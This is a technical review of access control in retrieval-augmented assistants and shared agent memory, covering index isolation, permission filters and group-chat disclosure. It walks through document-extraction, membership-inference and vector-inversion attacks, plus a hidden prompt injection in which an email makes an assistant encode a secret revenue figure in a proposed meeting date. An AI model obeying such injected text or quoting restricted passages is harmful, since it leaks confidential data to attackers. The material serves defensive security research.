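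Separate indexes give stronger isolation, since a search of B's index cannot return A's memo even if someone forgets the filter, but the software can still open the wrong index. The main drawback is duplication. According to *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026), a system with an index per role has to store a passage *m* times if *m* roles may read it. If a company has a separate index for each of its 40 departments, a safety manual they all use would need 40 copies. When a user may read most of the collection, a single index with filtering after the search is more efficient.

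A and B share few documents, so separate indexes for the two companies duplicate little. A filter on a shared index is more practical for the departments within A, which have many documents in common. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives a worked example of an insurance company that combines these methods. The company filters by metadata during the search, checks again afterwards, and keeps the most restricted class of documents in a separate index.

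The weakest option is to put A's memo in the context and instruct the model to ignore it. *Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) argues that such defenses work only with some probability. A filter that uses a language model has a similar weakness. *ARBITER* (2025), for example, reports 85 percent accuracy. Instructions may be worth adding, but only as a second layer.

### Copying an index through its assistant

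To extract documents, an attacker has to make the search return a passage and then make the model repeat it. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) therefore scores the two steps separately as well as together.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, built each attack prompt from two parts, one to steer the search and one to make the model copy its context. They sent 250 prompts to a system with an index of 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron, using random web text to steer the search. With GPT-3.5 as the model, the search returned 452 different emails, and 116 of the prompts produced answers that copied at least 20 tokens directly from the emails. The researchers also used 250 prompts to seek cases of particular diseases in 200,000 medical dialogues, and extracted 148 of the dialogues they wanted.

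Commercial systems were vulnerable too. *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a March 2024 attack on 25 randomly chosen custom GPTs, each of which leaked material from its documents within two queries. In a further test with 100 queries, the researchers copied 41 percent of a 77,000-word book and 3 percent of a 1,569,000-word collection of Wikipedia articles, or about 32,000 and 47,000 words. The attack copied a few hundred words per query in both cases, and the second percentage is lower because the collection was so much larger.

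Later attacks search the index more systematically. *SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026) starts with whatever passage the first query returns. It replaces some of the passage's tokens, using an embedding model on the attacker's computer to move the text's vector away from the vectors of the original passage and earlier variants. It then sends the altered text as the next query, with a command to copy the context. Each new passage returned becomes the starting point for further queries. The attacker doesn't need to know which embedding model the target uses or what its documents are about.

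Coşğun and colleagues tested five systems with 1,000 documents each. Using 1,000 or 2,000 queries, depending on the system, they recovered between 68.5 and 96.9 percent of the documents. They counted a document as recovered if its word-sequence overlap with the stolen text exceeded 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so some copies may have been incomplete. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones, so the results may not carry over to those. Lyu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ALDEN*, pursue the same goal differently, choosing queries by estimating which topics the index covers.

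Screening prompts and answers helped only a little. Coşğun and colleagues checked both with Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. It blocked between 1 and 41 percent of their queries, but they still recovered between 50.7 and 96.3 percent of the documents. A limit on queries per account might do more against bulk copying, because even the most efficient run needed about one query per document. At that rate, copying an index of a million documents would take around a million queries. The limit would not protect a single memo on a subject the attacker can name.

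Blocking exact copies does not fully protect the facts in a document either. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that removed any run of eight words matching a protected document. It eliminated copied passages of 20 tokens, but an attacker who sent three queries, adapting them to the replies, still recovered 48.3 percent of the hidden facts.

The attackers in these extraction experiments could search the whole index, as a member of the public can with a customer-service assistant. A permission filter limits attackers to documents their own account may read. Arceo and Narsing sent 90 prompt injections to a shared index. Between 62 and 80 percent retrieved another tenant's data without a filter, and none did with one. The filter doesn't have to recognize an attack, because it applies the same rule to every query. It cannot protect a publisher whose subscribers may read any article but must not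 copy the whole archive. Liu and colleagues found that only 16 of the 118 studies considered an attacker who was an authorized user.

### Testing whether a document is in the index

An attacker who already has a document may want to know whether the index contains it. Early attackers asked the system directly or had it fill in missing words, and detectors caught most of these attempts. *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Naseh, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes an interrogation attack that uses ordinary questions instead.

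A language model writes 30 yes-or-no questions about details in the document, and each query begins with a short summary so that the search will find the document if it is there. A second model works out the right answers from the attacker's copy. The attacker then scores the system's replies:

S = (number of correct answers − λ × number of "I don't know" answers) / 30

Here λ sets the penalty for a reply of "I don't know". That reply suggests that the system doesn't have the document, and a high score suggests that it does.

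For each of three scientific and medical collections, Naseh and colleagues tested 1,000 documents that were in the index and 1,000 that were not. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen document from the index scores higher than one from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Across four models, the attack's AUC ranged from 0.927 to 0.995. When they set the threshold so that only 1 percent of absent documents triggered a false alarm, the attack detected 26 to 91 percent of those present, an advantage of 0.25 to 0.90. A detector based on GPT-4o flagged only 1.2 percent of the attack's questions. Each document cost less than two cents to test.

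These tests used equal numbers of present and absent documents, so a positive result would often be less reliable in practice than in the tests. Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 documents, of which ten are in the index. Even in the best case, the attack would flag about nine of those ten and ten of the other 990, so more than half of the positive results would be wrong. The attack also works less well when the model can answer the questions from general knowledge.

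Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Five Queries Are Enough*, reduced the number of questions from 30 to five by asking for explanations instead of yes-or-no answers. A program splits each answer into sentences and uses a separate language model to check whether the attacker's document supports each one. The score is the share of answers with at least one supported sentence, minus the share that amount to "I don't know." On one of the three collections, with Microsoft's Phi-4 as the model, the attack detected 90.6 percent of the documents that were in the index, at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Naseh and colleagues' 30-question attack had detected 88.7 percent with the same collection and model but a different search model.

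Nguyen and colleagues also report that the interrogation attack detected almost nothing at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, but they had limited it to five questions. Five yes-or-no answers can produce only a few different scores, so there may be no threshold that keeps false alarms that low and still detects anything. The comparison is fair for attacks limited to five questions, but it does not show that the original 30-question attack was weak.

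Malicious queries remain difficult to detect. GPT-4 detected about 6 percent of Nguyen and colleagues' questions. Mirabel, which looks for queries unusually similar to a single document, caught more of them but also flagged up to 88 percent of harmless queries. That many false alarms would make the assistant useless for ordinary customers, who also ask about particular documents.

A permission filter applied during the search prevents both attacks between tenants. If the search skips A's memo whenever B asks a question, the content of the answers gives B an advantage of 0. A public assistant lacks this protection because everyone may search all its documents. If revealing that a patient's record is in the index would cause harm, the operator has to leave the record out.

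### Recovering text from stored vectors

A vector database can reveal the text it was built from, even though each vector looks like a meaningless list of numbers and companies sometimes treat the database as if it were anonymized. The embedding model gives the same text practically the same vector every time, so an attacker who obtains the vector of A's sentence and knows which model produced it can embed all 100 plausible versions of the sentence, one for each price, and see which vector matches.

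For longer or less predictable text, the attacker can use a decoder, a program trained to turn vectors back into words. The best-known one is Vec2Text, which John Morris and colleagues introduced in 2023. It guesses the text, embeds the guess, compares the result with the stored vector, and revises the guess to bring the two vectors closer. In one study that Liu and colleagues surveyed, Vec2Text's reconstructions from unprotected vectors scored 83 out of 100 for overlap with the original wording.

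B would not normally see any vectors when using the assistant, but they can leak through a stolen backup, an interface that returns them along with search results, or the company that hosts the database. OWASP, a nonprofit that catalogs software security flaws, covers both recovering text from vectors and leaks between tenants under "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses" in its 2025 list of risks for language-model applications. A company therefore needs to protect its vectors as carefully as the documents they came from.

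Encrypting the vectors can help. The same study in Liu and colleagues' survey used encryption that preserves the distances between vectors, so search still works, and it reduced the overlap score from 83 to 12. But a thief can still use those distances to see which documents resemble each other.

*Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes schemes that use a similar idea for access control. They transform the vectors differently for each access policy, for example by rotating them, so that a query matches only documents under the same policy. If *R* is a rotation, (Rx) · (Ry) = x · y, so the similarities within one group of documents stay the same. The search therefore still works, but rotation doesn't hide how the documents relate to each other. None of these methods stops the model from quoting a passage once the software has retrieved it.

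### Permissions that are correct but too broad

A filter enforces the ACL even if the ACL is wrong. Suppose the HR director at A saves a salary spreadsheet in a folder that all staff may open. Nobody notices for years, because they would have to know where to look. Once the company installs an assistant that searches every folder, an engineer's question about typical pay for team leaders can bring up the spreadsheet, and the filter correctly allows it because the ACL gives the engineer access.

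Microsoft 365 Copilot, which searches a company's emails and files, has made this problem familiar. As an example of a leak during routine use, without any attack, Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft cite a November 2024 report on the technology site Slashdot that customers had discovered Copilot could let them read HR documents and CEOs' emails. Copilot is meant to answer only from material its user has permission to open, so the likely cause is careless sharing. Bhatt and colleagues also cite an August 2024 article in The Register about companies sidelining AI assistants over data governance.

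The company has to find and correct the faulty sharing settings, preferably before it turns the assistant on, because better filtering during the search would not have kept the spreadsheet from the engineer. It could start by looking for salaries, contracts and medical information in files that everyone may read. It also needs to check the labels that software or staff attach to documents. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which some defenses remained vulnerable when 5 to 10 percent of the labels were wrong.

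Some secrets can leak even if every ACL is correct. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that models can combine harmless passages from several documents to infer something sensitive. For example, A's finance office might publish a monthly wage bill of $2,418,000 in May and $2,426,500 in June. If a staff newsletter mentions that the only change was one new engineer, that engineer earns $8,500 a month. A person could work this out too, but an assistant can find the three documents in seconds. A filter that judges each passage separately will allow all three.

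### Permissions that go stale

The index usually stores a copy of each document's ACL with every passage, so changing a document's permissions requires rewriting the metadata of all its passages. If an engineer leaves the bid team at nine in the morning and the index updates its permissions at midnight, the assistant can still show the engineer the $41.7 million memo for 15 hours, although the file itself would no longer open. The software can close this gap by checking the current ACL in the original file system for the few passages that the search returns. Filtering after the search works well here as a second check, in addition to the filter that has already run.

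Copies and summaries are harder to keep up to date, because they often lose their connection to the original. If someone pastes the bid into a project report, the report has its own ACL, and restricting the memo has no effect on it. An assistant may also write a summary of several documents and store it in the index for later searches. The safe rule is that only people who may read every source may read the summary:

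ACL(summary) = ACL(source 1) ∩ ACL(source 2) ∩ … ∩ ACL(source *n*)

If the summary draws on the bid memo and the salary spreadsheet, perhaps only the chief executive is on both access control lists (ACLs) and can read it. The system has to record each summary's sources and recalculate who can read it when any of their ACLs changes. Requiring readers to be on every source's list is strict, since a summary may leave out everything confidential, but software can't reliably tell when it does.

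The same problem arises for each fact in a knowledge graph, a network that links people, projects and other things using information from the documents. An assistant might start with the harbour project, which the engineer may read about, and follow a link to its manager and another to the manager's salary. Checking permissions only at the starting point would expose the salary to the engineer. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system called Retrieval Pivot that checks authorization at every step through the graph. For such checks to work, each link needs the permissions of the document it came from, and if two documents support the same link, the system has to record both.

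Text from a deleted document may still be recoverable, because many indexes only mark its vector as deleted. Removing the vector would break the links that the search follows. *Ghost Vectors*, a study reported by Liu and colleagues, found that these vectors stay in the index and that an attacker with access to them can recover text until the operator rebuilds the index. The recovered text was a poor match for the original, with an overlap of 0.207 on a scale from 0 to 1. On clinical notes, the overlap was only 0.009, but Liu and colleagues attribute this to a decoder that was not suited to medical language, so a better one might recover more. Regularly changing the encryption keys reduced the recovery of deleted text from 0.207 to 0.

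## Answers that several people will read

A permission filter on a document index usually checks each document's ACL against only the user who asked. Slack, for example, says that its AI features use only data the requesting member can access. This check is enough if nobody else reads the answer.

Suppose a project manager at company A is allowed to read both the harbour bid and the pay of everyone on the project. In a group chat with the engineer and the HR director, the manager asks the assistant why the project's costs are rising. The software retrieves the pay list because the manager has access to it, and the assistant posts an answer that quotes salaries. The engineer now knows what colleagues earn, although the filter worked as designed.

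Email has the same problem, because the person who asks for a draft is not the person who will receive the email. When one author of a shared document asks the assistant to improve a paragraph, it may draw on that author's private files for text that every co-author will see. In a workplace channel, the software may not even check the asker's permissions. Claude Tag, an assistant for Slack channels in public beta, uses connections that an administrator has set up for the whole channel. Anthropic warns that Claude can therefore summarize a document for someone who cannot open it.

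Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants that involve people other than their primary user in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*. They trace the problems to a "single-user assumption", meaning that designers organize an assistant's information and authority around one primary user, and other people become involved later. Some of those people, such as the recipient of an email, may never use the assistant.

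### The all-participants rule

Bhatt and colleagues propose that the software check everyone involved before it gives the model any retrieved text. If *R* is the set of participants, the documents that may enter the context are

permitted(R) = {d : R ⊆ ACL(d)}

A document is permitted only if every participant is on its access control list (ACL). For an email, the participants are the sender and all the recipients, including anyone copied in. For a jointly edited document, they are all the people who can open it, whether or not they have done so. Bhatt and colleagues apply the same principle to fine-tuned models, which the participants may use only if all of them may read the training documents.

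Suppose the project manager's question could draw on five documents.

| Document | Project manager | Engineer | HR director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tender rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bid memo | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cost estimate for the quay wall | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pay list for the project team | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hiring plan | Yes | No | Yes |

If the manager asks in private, the assistant can use all five. If the engineer is also in the chat, it can use the first three. If the HR director is there instead, it can use the tender rules, the pay list and the hiring plan. If all three people are present, it can use only the tender rules, so it can't explain why costs are rising.

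Adding a reader can never enlarge the set of documents that everyone is allowed to read, and in a big group that set may shrink to almost nothing. The engineer and the HR director are each allowed to read 60 percent of these documents. If five people had that much access to a company's files and their permissions were unrelated, about 8 percent of the files would be open to all five. With ten people, it would be about 0.6 percent. People who work together tend to have access to the same folders, so the shared set probably shrinks less within a team than across departments.

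### A secret in a meeting date

The rule also protects against outsiders who try to trick the assistant. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, Alice has an email assistant that can search her mailbox. Bob, who can't access the mailbox, sends her a friendly message asking her to suggest a day for a meeting. In text that Alice can't see, he tells the assistant to look up Project X's revenue in millions and propose the date with that number.

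Alice asks the assistant to draft a reply. The software searches her mailbox using both her request and Bob's email, and finds a message that gives the revenue as $7 million. The assistant suggests meeting on "7th May", Alice approves the draft, and Bob learns the revenue. Bhatt and colleagues don't report how often such an attack succeeds. A date can reveal more than one digit. If company A's bid has 100 plausible values, Bob could assign each value to one of the next 100 days and learn the exact bid from a single reply.

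Reviewing the draft doesn't help Alice, because 7 May is a reasonable day for a meeting. Even if she knows the revenue, she has no reason to connect it with the date. An output filter that searches for the project's name or for sums of money finds neither. Filters on incoming mail may catch some hidden instructions, but Bhatt and colleagues point out that the request is not necessarily suspicious. Alice's manager might legitimately ask for the same figure by email. Whether the reply is a leak depends on who will read it, which these filters do not check.

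Bhatt and colleagues argue that systems separating instructions from data would not stop the attack either. One such system, CaMeL, plans its steps from the user's own request, so text it reads later can't add new ones. But Bob doesn't need a new step, because replying to him already involves reading his email, searching Alice's mailbox and writing back. The hidden text only influences what the search looks for and which date the reply contains.

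CaMeL also enforces policies on data, and Bhatt and colleagues say that an attacker can get around these by disguising the secret. They give little support for this claim, and whether it is true depends on the policy. A policy that inspects the reply's wording would miss "7th May", but one that restricts everything the model writes after reading the revenue message would block the reply however it is worded.

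Under the all-participants rule, the software keeps the revenue message out of the context because Bob isn't allowed to read it. The model might still follow the hidden instruction and propose a date, but the date would reveal nothing because the model never received the figure.

### When the user wants to share

One objection to a strict intersection is that people often write to others to tell them something they can't look up. If the project manager wants to give a supplier a delivery date from an internal schedule, the assistant can't help with this ordinary email under that rule.

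Bhatt and colleagues propose asking the user for explicit consent. If Alice reviews each draft, the software can ask her before it uses a document that Bob may not read. If the assistant sends emails without review, the software must leave the document out. Alice learns much more from a request that names the source than from the draft alone. She would find it odd to be asked to use a message about Project X's revenue in a reply about a meeting, but "7th May" in the draft would look normal. Bhatt and colleagues did not test how people respond to such requests, and users who see them many times a day may approve them without reading.

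Consent also assumes that the user has the right to share the information. Alice can decide whether to reveal her own plans. But the project manager's permission to read the pay list doesn't include permission to share the salaries, and the people on the list have no say in whether the manager shares them.

Controlling access by whole document can also be too coarse. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an employee who is unavailable from 10 to 11 because of a medical appointment. Colleagues arranging a meeting need the time but not the reason. If both are in the same calendar entry, the rule withholds both, and consent to use the entry gives the model both. A company can avoid this by storing the busy times as a separate record that more people may read.

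Gupta and colleagues also distinguish between whether a user is allowed to have information and whether that information is appropriate for the task. The all-participants rule covers only permission. Even if everyone in a chat is allowed to know about a coworker's illness, the assistant may have no good reason to mention it when assigning work.

In Teams group chats, Microsoft's Copilot asks for a form of consent before it shares some answers, a feature in public preview. According to Microsoft, Copilot draws on the files and chats available to the person who asks. Everyone sees the answer at once if all members can open its sources or if it comes from the web. Otherwise, the asker sees a private preview and can approve or reject it. By then the model has already read the restricted sources, so the asker has to judge a finished answer. In Alice's case, the date would look harmless, but the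 preview itself would be a clue that the answer used something restricted.

Like other refusals, rejecting the preview can leak information, because everyone in the chat is told that a response could not be shared. Since a preview appears only when some members can't open a source, the message reveals that Copilot found restricted material. Removing the message would hardly help, because the others saw the question and would notice the missing answer. Copilot could instead answer from the sources that everyone may read, as the all-participants rule requires.

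Claude Tag asks for consent earlier but in more general terms. Anthropic says that when a task needs a user's own calendar or email, Claude privately asks for permission to use that person's connections. The user can choose to review every result before it appears in the channel, or let Claude post directly unless an automatic check finds sensitive content, such as pay records or legal material. The check does not consider whether others in the channel have the same access, and Anthropic describes it as a screen rather than a guarantee. It might well let a meeting date through. On the Enterprise plan, an administrator can require review of every result that uses a personal connection.

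### Personal memory in a group

When an assistant has saved notes about one user, normally only that user may read them. The all-participants rule therefore excludes these notes once a second person can see the answers.

OpenAI takes this approach in ChatGPT's shared projects, which are collections of chats, files and instructions that several people use. According to OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT*, a shared project has no access to a member's personal memories or custom instructions, and nobody can change this setting. OpenAI also said in *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) that it never shares personal memory with anyone in a group chat. According to *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, OpenAI has been winding down group chats since July 9, 2026, and people can no longer start or join them.

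The alternative is to give the model the notes and rely on it not to reveal private information. Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026), in *MuPPET*, tested this with 562 synthetic workplace conversations, in which an assistant had to answer a question on behalf of one employee. Its notes contained private information about that employee, such as a health condition. To compare group conversations with private ones, the researchers told the models in both cases whom to keep the information from. GPT-5.5 leaked it in 27 percent of group conversations and 14 percent of private ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 23 and 10 percent. Six of the seven models leaked more often in groups.

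Ruzzetti and colleagues explain why secrets are harder to keep when a group will read the answer. With *K* private facts and *N* recipients, the assistant has to get *N* × *K* combinations right, and one mistake leaks a secret. Ten facts and 19 coworkers make 190 combinations. Excluding the notes avoids this problem, but they may also contain preferences the assistant needs. Without them, it might volunteer someone with a chronic illness for extra shifts.

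### Readers who arrive later or work elsewhere

The software can check only the readers it knows about when the model produces the answer. Suppose the project manager and the engineer discuss the bid with an assistant on Monday, and the HR director joins their chat on Tuesday. Monday's answers complied with the rule at the time, but they are still in the chat. Microsoft says that in Teams, people who join later receive the shared chat with its earlier prompts and Copilot responses.

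Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that permissions change and leave the problem to future work. A system could treat each answer like a stored summary and hide it from new members who aren't allowed to read all its sources. It would also have to hide later messages that quote the answer, which is harder to do reliably. Starting a new chat is simpler. When someone turns a private Copilot conversation into a group chat, they can choose which messages to bring.

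Adding a file to a shared ChatGPT project shares it with all current and future members, who can download it. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may also use the file in answers that other members see. Members with edit access can invite more people, and on personal plans the owner can let any logged-in user with the link join. An engineer who adds a bid memo for two colleagues therefore can't assume that only they will read it.

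Claude Tag's memory belongs to the channel rather than to a person. Anthropic says that if a private channel becomes public, Claude keeps using the notes it saved there. Anyone in the channel can ask Claude to list the notes or to look back at earlier sessions. According to Anthropic, the transcripts of those sessions contain what Claude retrieved as well as what it posted. A new member may therefore be able to learn something that Claude read but never posted.

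An outside recipient is seldom on any internal ACL, so the rule leaves only public documents and those that the company has already shared with that person. Bhatt and colleagues add that if no fine-tuned model is available to everyone involved, the system should use a general-purpose public one. Anthropic avoids much of the problem by keeping Claude out of Slack channels shared with another company and turning it off by default in channels that include a guest, according to its *Restrict where Claude Tag operates*. An email assistant can't avoid outsiders so easily, and it can't prevent a recipient from forwarding the message to somebody whose permissions it never checked.

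### Facts that reveal more in combination

An assistant can have a complete list of an answer's readers without knowing what they already know. Suppose company A shares a planning document with a subcontractor, and the document lists the quay wall as 40 percent of A's bid. The assistant is allowed to use that figure in an email to the subcontractor, because everyone involved is allowed to read the document. But if the subcontractor quoted $16.68 million for the whole wall and A passed on that cost unchanged, the subcontractor can divide by 0.40 to work out A's bid of $41.7 million.

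*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, lists leaks from combined facts and from inference across sessions as the two least-protected risks. Of the governance mechanisms it covers, only information-flow control, which tracks where data goes as a system uses it, addresses both. Tracking A's data might show that an answer combines several of A's documents, but it would not show what the subcontractor can work out from its own records.

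## Persistent memory that serves more than one user

A document usually has an owner and an ACL that somebody set before it was indexed. The assistant's software writes memories itself, often without the user noticing, so a memory has no owner or ACL unless the software records them. What the software stored with the engineer's note about the $41.7 million bid determines whether the HR director's next conversation can draw on it.

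Sharing memory between users is often useful. Once one user has explained to an assistant how a cost database is organized, the others don't have to. But shared memory can also cause disclosure, in which one user learns another's secret, or contamination, in which one user's preferences or conventions wrongly change another's results, even if nobody learns anything confidential.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a hypothetical case of disclosure. An assistant writes one researcher's preferred crystallography methods into a "playbook" for the whole group. When a colleague asks what the group is working on, the assistant summarizes the playbook and reveals unpublished work. The playbook would cause contamination if the assistant applied the first researcher's settings to a colleague's experiment that needed different ones.

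### How a note loses its owner

A language model writes a memory by reading a conversation and picking out statements worth keeping. This is the easiest time to record who owns the memory, because the software can identify the logged-in user, but a careless default can lose that information. Chat memory in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, used a default conversation ID. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-41712* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, this default could expose one user's data to another if developers did not override it. Presumably, conversations without their own ID shared the same history.

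It can be unclear who should control a note even when the login is correct. If the HR director tells the assistant what the engineer earns, the director is the author, but the secret is also the engineer's, so a single owner field can't represent both people's claims.

The software then stores the note and may later merge it with others to save space. Suppose it combines the engineer's note about the bid with the director's note that pay for the bid team will rise by 4 percent. The result might be "The $41.7 million bid allows for a 4 percent pay rise." If the merged note keeps only the engineer as owner, the engineer learns about the pay rise. If it keeps both owners and either may read it, each learns the other's secret. As with document summaries, the safe rule is that only people who may read every source may read the result.

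*Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026) tested this rule in a simulation of company departments that share a memory. Restricted information leaked when access to each record depended on its content, but not when derived records inherited their sources' restrictions. This was true for both of the database layouts tested. However, the simulator knew the true sources of every record. In a real assistant, it is hard to tell which sentences in the context influenced a summary.

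Merging can also make a note sound more certain than the original statement. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which stored notes sometimes stated a claim more confidently than the user had. For example, "We might go in at about $41.7 million" could become "The bid is $41.7 million", and a later user could not tell that the first user was unsure.

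Retrieval uses the same kind of nearest-neighbor search and filters as a document index. Lin and colleagues state the requirement as

R(q, π, M) ⊆ {m ∈ M : π ∈ scope(m)}

where R is what the search returns when principal π sends query q to memory M, and scope(m) is the set of principals who may currently read memory m. In words, the search may return only records that the person asking may read. The condition covers individual records, so if the software assembles several of them into a new summary, it needs a separate check before releasing that summary.

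Users can also damage memories that they are allowed to read. In *AIM* (2026), a design in which several users and agents share one index, each memory has an owner and a public or private label. Everyone can read public memories, but only the user who created a memory can change or delete it. Without that rule, the HR director's assistant could overwrite the engineer's explanation of the cost database. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) argues that isolation has to cover merging, publication, deletion and audit, as well as storage and retrieval.

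### Finding out what others have stored

A system can disclose one user's memories to another without any attacker if it stores all users' memories in one pool and ignores ownership when it searches them. *MemLeak* (2026), by Priyanka Mudgal and colleagues, traced such leaks using synthetic users. Lin and colleagues report that Mudgal's team found any one of three measures could block the leak: a separate partition for each user, a filter on the recorded owner, or an ownership check on the search results.

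None of these helps if the software recorded the wrong owner, for example by labelling the engineer's note as the director's or writing it to the director's partition.

An attacker can also try to extract memories by asking for them. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) cites MEXTRA, a 2025 attack that recovered private conversations between users and an assistant using only carefully worded queries, with no access to the assistant's internals. Lin and colleagues explain that ADAM, a 2026 attack, uses the replies to estimate what kinds of private records the memory contains, then chooses its next query accordingly.

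ADAM's success rate is the share of attempts that recover at least one record the attacker had not seen before. It doesn't measure how much of the memory the attacker obtains. If ten attempts each recovered one new record from a memory of 1,000, the success rate would be 100 percent, but the attacker would have only 1 percent of the records.

In *MRMMIA*, Chen, Pang and Wang (2026) tested membership inference instead. Their attacker already has a statement, such as a record that someone bought a particular item at a named shop on a certain day, and wants to know whether it is in the assistant's memory. A language model turns the statement into several questions, each leaving out one detail and giving the others as context. The attacker might ask what the person bought at that shop on that day, and then "how do you know it?" Another model scores how well the replies match the statement, and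 the attacker averages the scores.

The researchers tested the attack on two memory systems, Mem0 and MemGPT, with three collections of conversations. For each user, they stored some memories and left others out, so that the assistant often had information related to the missing ones. The attack's AUC was between 0.97 and 1.00. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it detected 45 to 91 percent of the stored statements. They used a model with 7 billion parameters, so a larger one might behave differently.

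Naseh and colleagues' interrogation attack, which works well on document indexes, did much worse here. At the same false-alarm rate, it detected nothing in two of the three collections and 43 to 50 percent in the third. Chen and colleagues argue that an assistant can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question from related memories. If its memories include that someone cycles to work, it may well answer yes when asked whether that person bought a bicycle pump.

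As with document indexes, proper separation prevents this attack between tenants. But if B can question an assistant that uses A's memory, membership inference may be the smaller problem, because B can also learn a detail they don't know by asking a question that leaves it out.

### A service that checked the company but not the team

Margalit and colleagues tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service they had built. Within one tenant, they set up four teams of six AI agents. One agent in each team stored two secrets, one for its team and one for itself alone. All 24 agents then searched for all eight secrets, using each secret's own text as the query. The searching agent was entitled to the record in 28 of these 192 searches and not entitled to it in the other 164.

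The search returned the secret in 72 of the 164 forbidden cases, or 43.9 percent, and failed to return it in four of the 28 permitted ones. In 20 of the forbidden cases, a member of an agent's own team searched for that agent's private secret, which a filter on teams would not block. These account for at most 20 of the 72 leaks, so at least 52 of the other 144 searches returned a secret to a different team.

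In a separate test in the same study, agents searched for 40 facts that belonged to another team, and none of the 80 searches returned any of them. Margalit and colleagues do not reconcile this result with the 43.9 percent figure, so that figure is good evidence of a fault but a poor estimate of how often ordinary searches would leak.

The service also let callers fetch a record directly by its number. With a key for the whole tenant, all 164 requests for records outside the agent's scope succeeded. This was expected, since such a key gives access to everything the company has stored. The result shows only that a company should not give that key to every agent.

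The researchers found the actual defect when they gave agents their own keys. Agents at trust level 1 were supposed to read only their own team's records, while those at level 2 could read across teams. Yet a level-1 agent fetched another team's record. The service had identified the agent correctly, but the code that handled the request checked only the tenant, not the agent's team or trust level. In company A, this would be like an engineer's assistant opening the HR team's notes because both teams work for A.

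MemClaw's operators fixed this the next day. In a larger test after the fix, all 36 forbidden requests by level-1 agents failed and all 36 permitted requests by level-2 agents succeeded. That test did not cover the search fault. The study also did not test whether one company could read another's memories, because every agent belonged to the same tenant.

After the fix, a forbidden request gets the reply "not found", so the agent can't tell whether the record exists. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed standard format for memory operations, takes the same precaution when someone tries to approve, delete or merge a record by number. Its software checks that the record belongs to the agent named in the session, and gives the same vague error whichever check fails. But all operators of the user interface share one access key, so these checks don't separate one operator from another.

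Permissions also change after the software has written a memory. Collaborative Memory, a 2025 design by Alireza Rezazadeh and colleagues, handles this with a graph of who may use what. Lin and colleagues describe the graph as links between principals and resources that change over time, and *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) adds that the design tags information with where it came from. If the engineer leaves the bid team, the software can remove the engineer's link to the bid memo. Any memory tagged as coming from that memo should then stop appearing in the engineer's searches, without anyone editing the memory.

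The design depends on complete provenance tags, because a note that came partly from the memo but doesn't list it would stay visible. Margalit and colleagues credit Collaborative Memory with making provenance immutable, so that later processing can't overwrite it. They also note that none of the earlier shared-memory systems they reviewed, including Collaborative Memory, had reported tests of its access rules on a live service. Their experience with MemClaw is a good argument for such tests, since the written rules were sound but one piece of code didn't apply them.

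### When one user's convention becomes another's wrong answer

Even a perfect permission check doesn't prevent contamination, because the second user may be allowed to read the first user's note. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that answers questions about hospital records. One user asks how many patients there were last year, explains that "last year" means the past 12 months, and correctly gets the answer 2. A later user asks the same question, meaning the calendar year but not saying so. The correct answer is 0, but the assistant reuses the stored definition and answers 2.

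To measure this, Yang and colleagues ran each later task with and without the earlier conversation in memory. This resembles the test for noninterference, but strict noninterference would also forbid helpful changes, which are the reason for sharing a memory. Yang and colleagues therefore counted a change as contamination only if it made the later user's result worse because the assistant applied something outside its original context.

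The researchers wrote 34 conventions that were reasonable for one user but likely to cause errors for another, and paired each with up to three related tasks. Some conventions changed the meaning of a term, for example by counting microbiology cultures as lab tests. Others changed a calculation, for instance by rounding costs to the nearest whole number. The rest changed a procedure. In one of these, a user approved of leaving out messages with links when counting activity in a workplace chat, and the assistant also left them out when another user asked for a ranking by total messages.

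The tests used GPT-4o with two kinds of shared memory. EHRAgent, which writes code to query hospital databases, saved earlier questions with the code that answered them and retrieved these pairs as examples. In a simulated Slack workspace, the assistant could see the full history of everyone's requests. The table gives the percentage of later runs that contamination affected.

| Setting | Meaning | Calculation | Procedure | All | All, after cleaning |
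|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital database MIMIC-III | 59 | 69 | 44 | 60 | 41 |
| Hospital database eICU | 89 | 67 | 64 | 71 | 33 |
| Simulated Slack | 83 | 20 | 67 | 57 | 6 |

These rates do not measure how often contamination happens in an office, because the researchers chose conventions that would conflict with the later tasks and used only tasks that the assistant completed correctly without them. The experiment does show that the assistant usually failed to notice when a stored convention didn't apply. Users would often have failed to notice too, since 98 percent of the failures with the eICU database were wrong answers, and the assistant gave no answer in only 2 percent.

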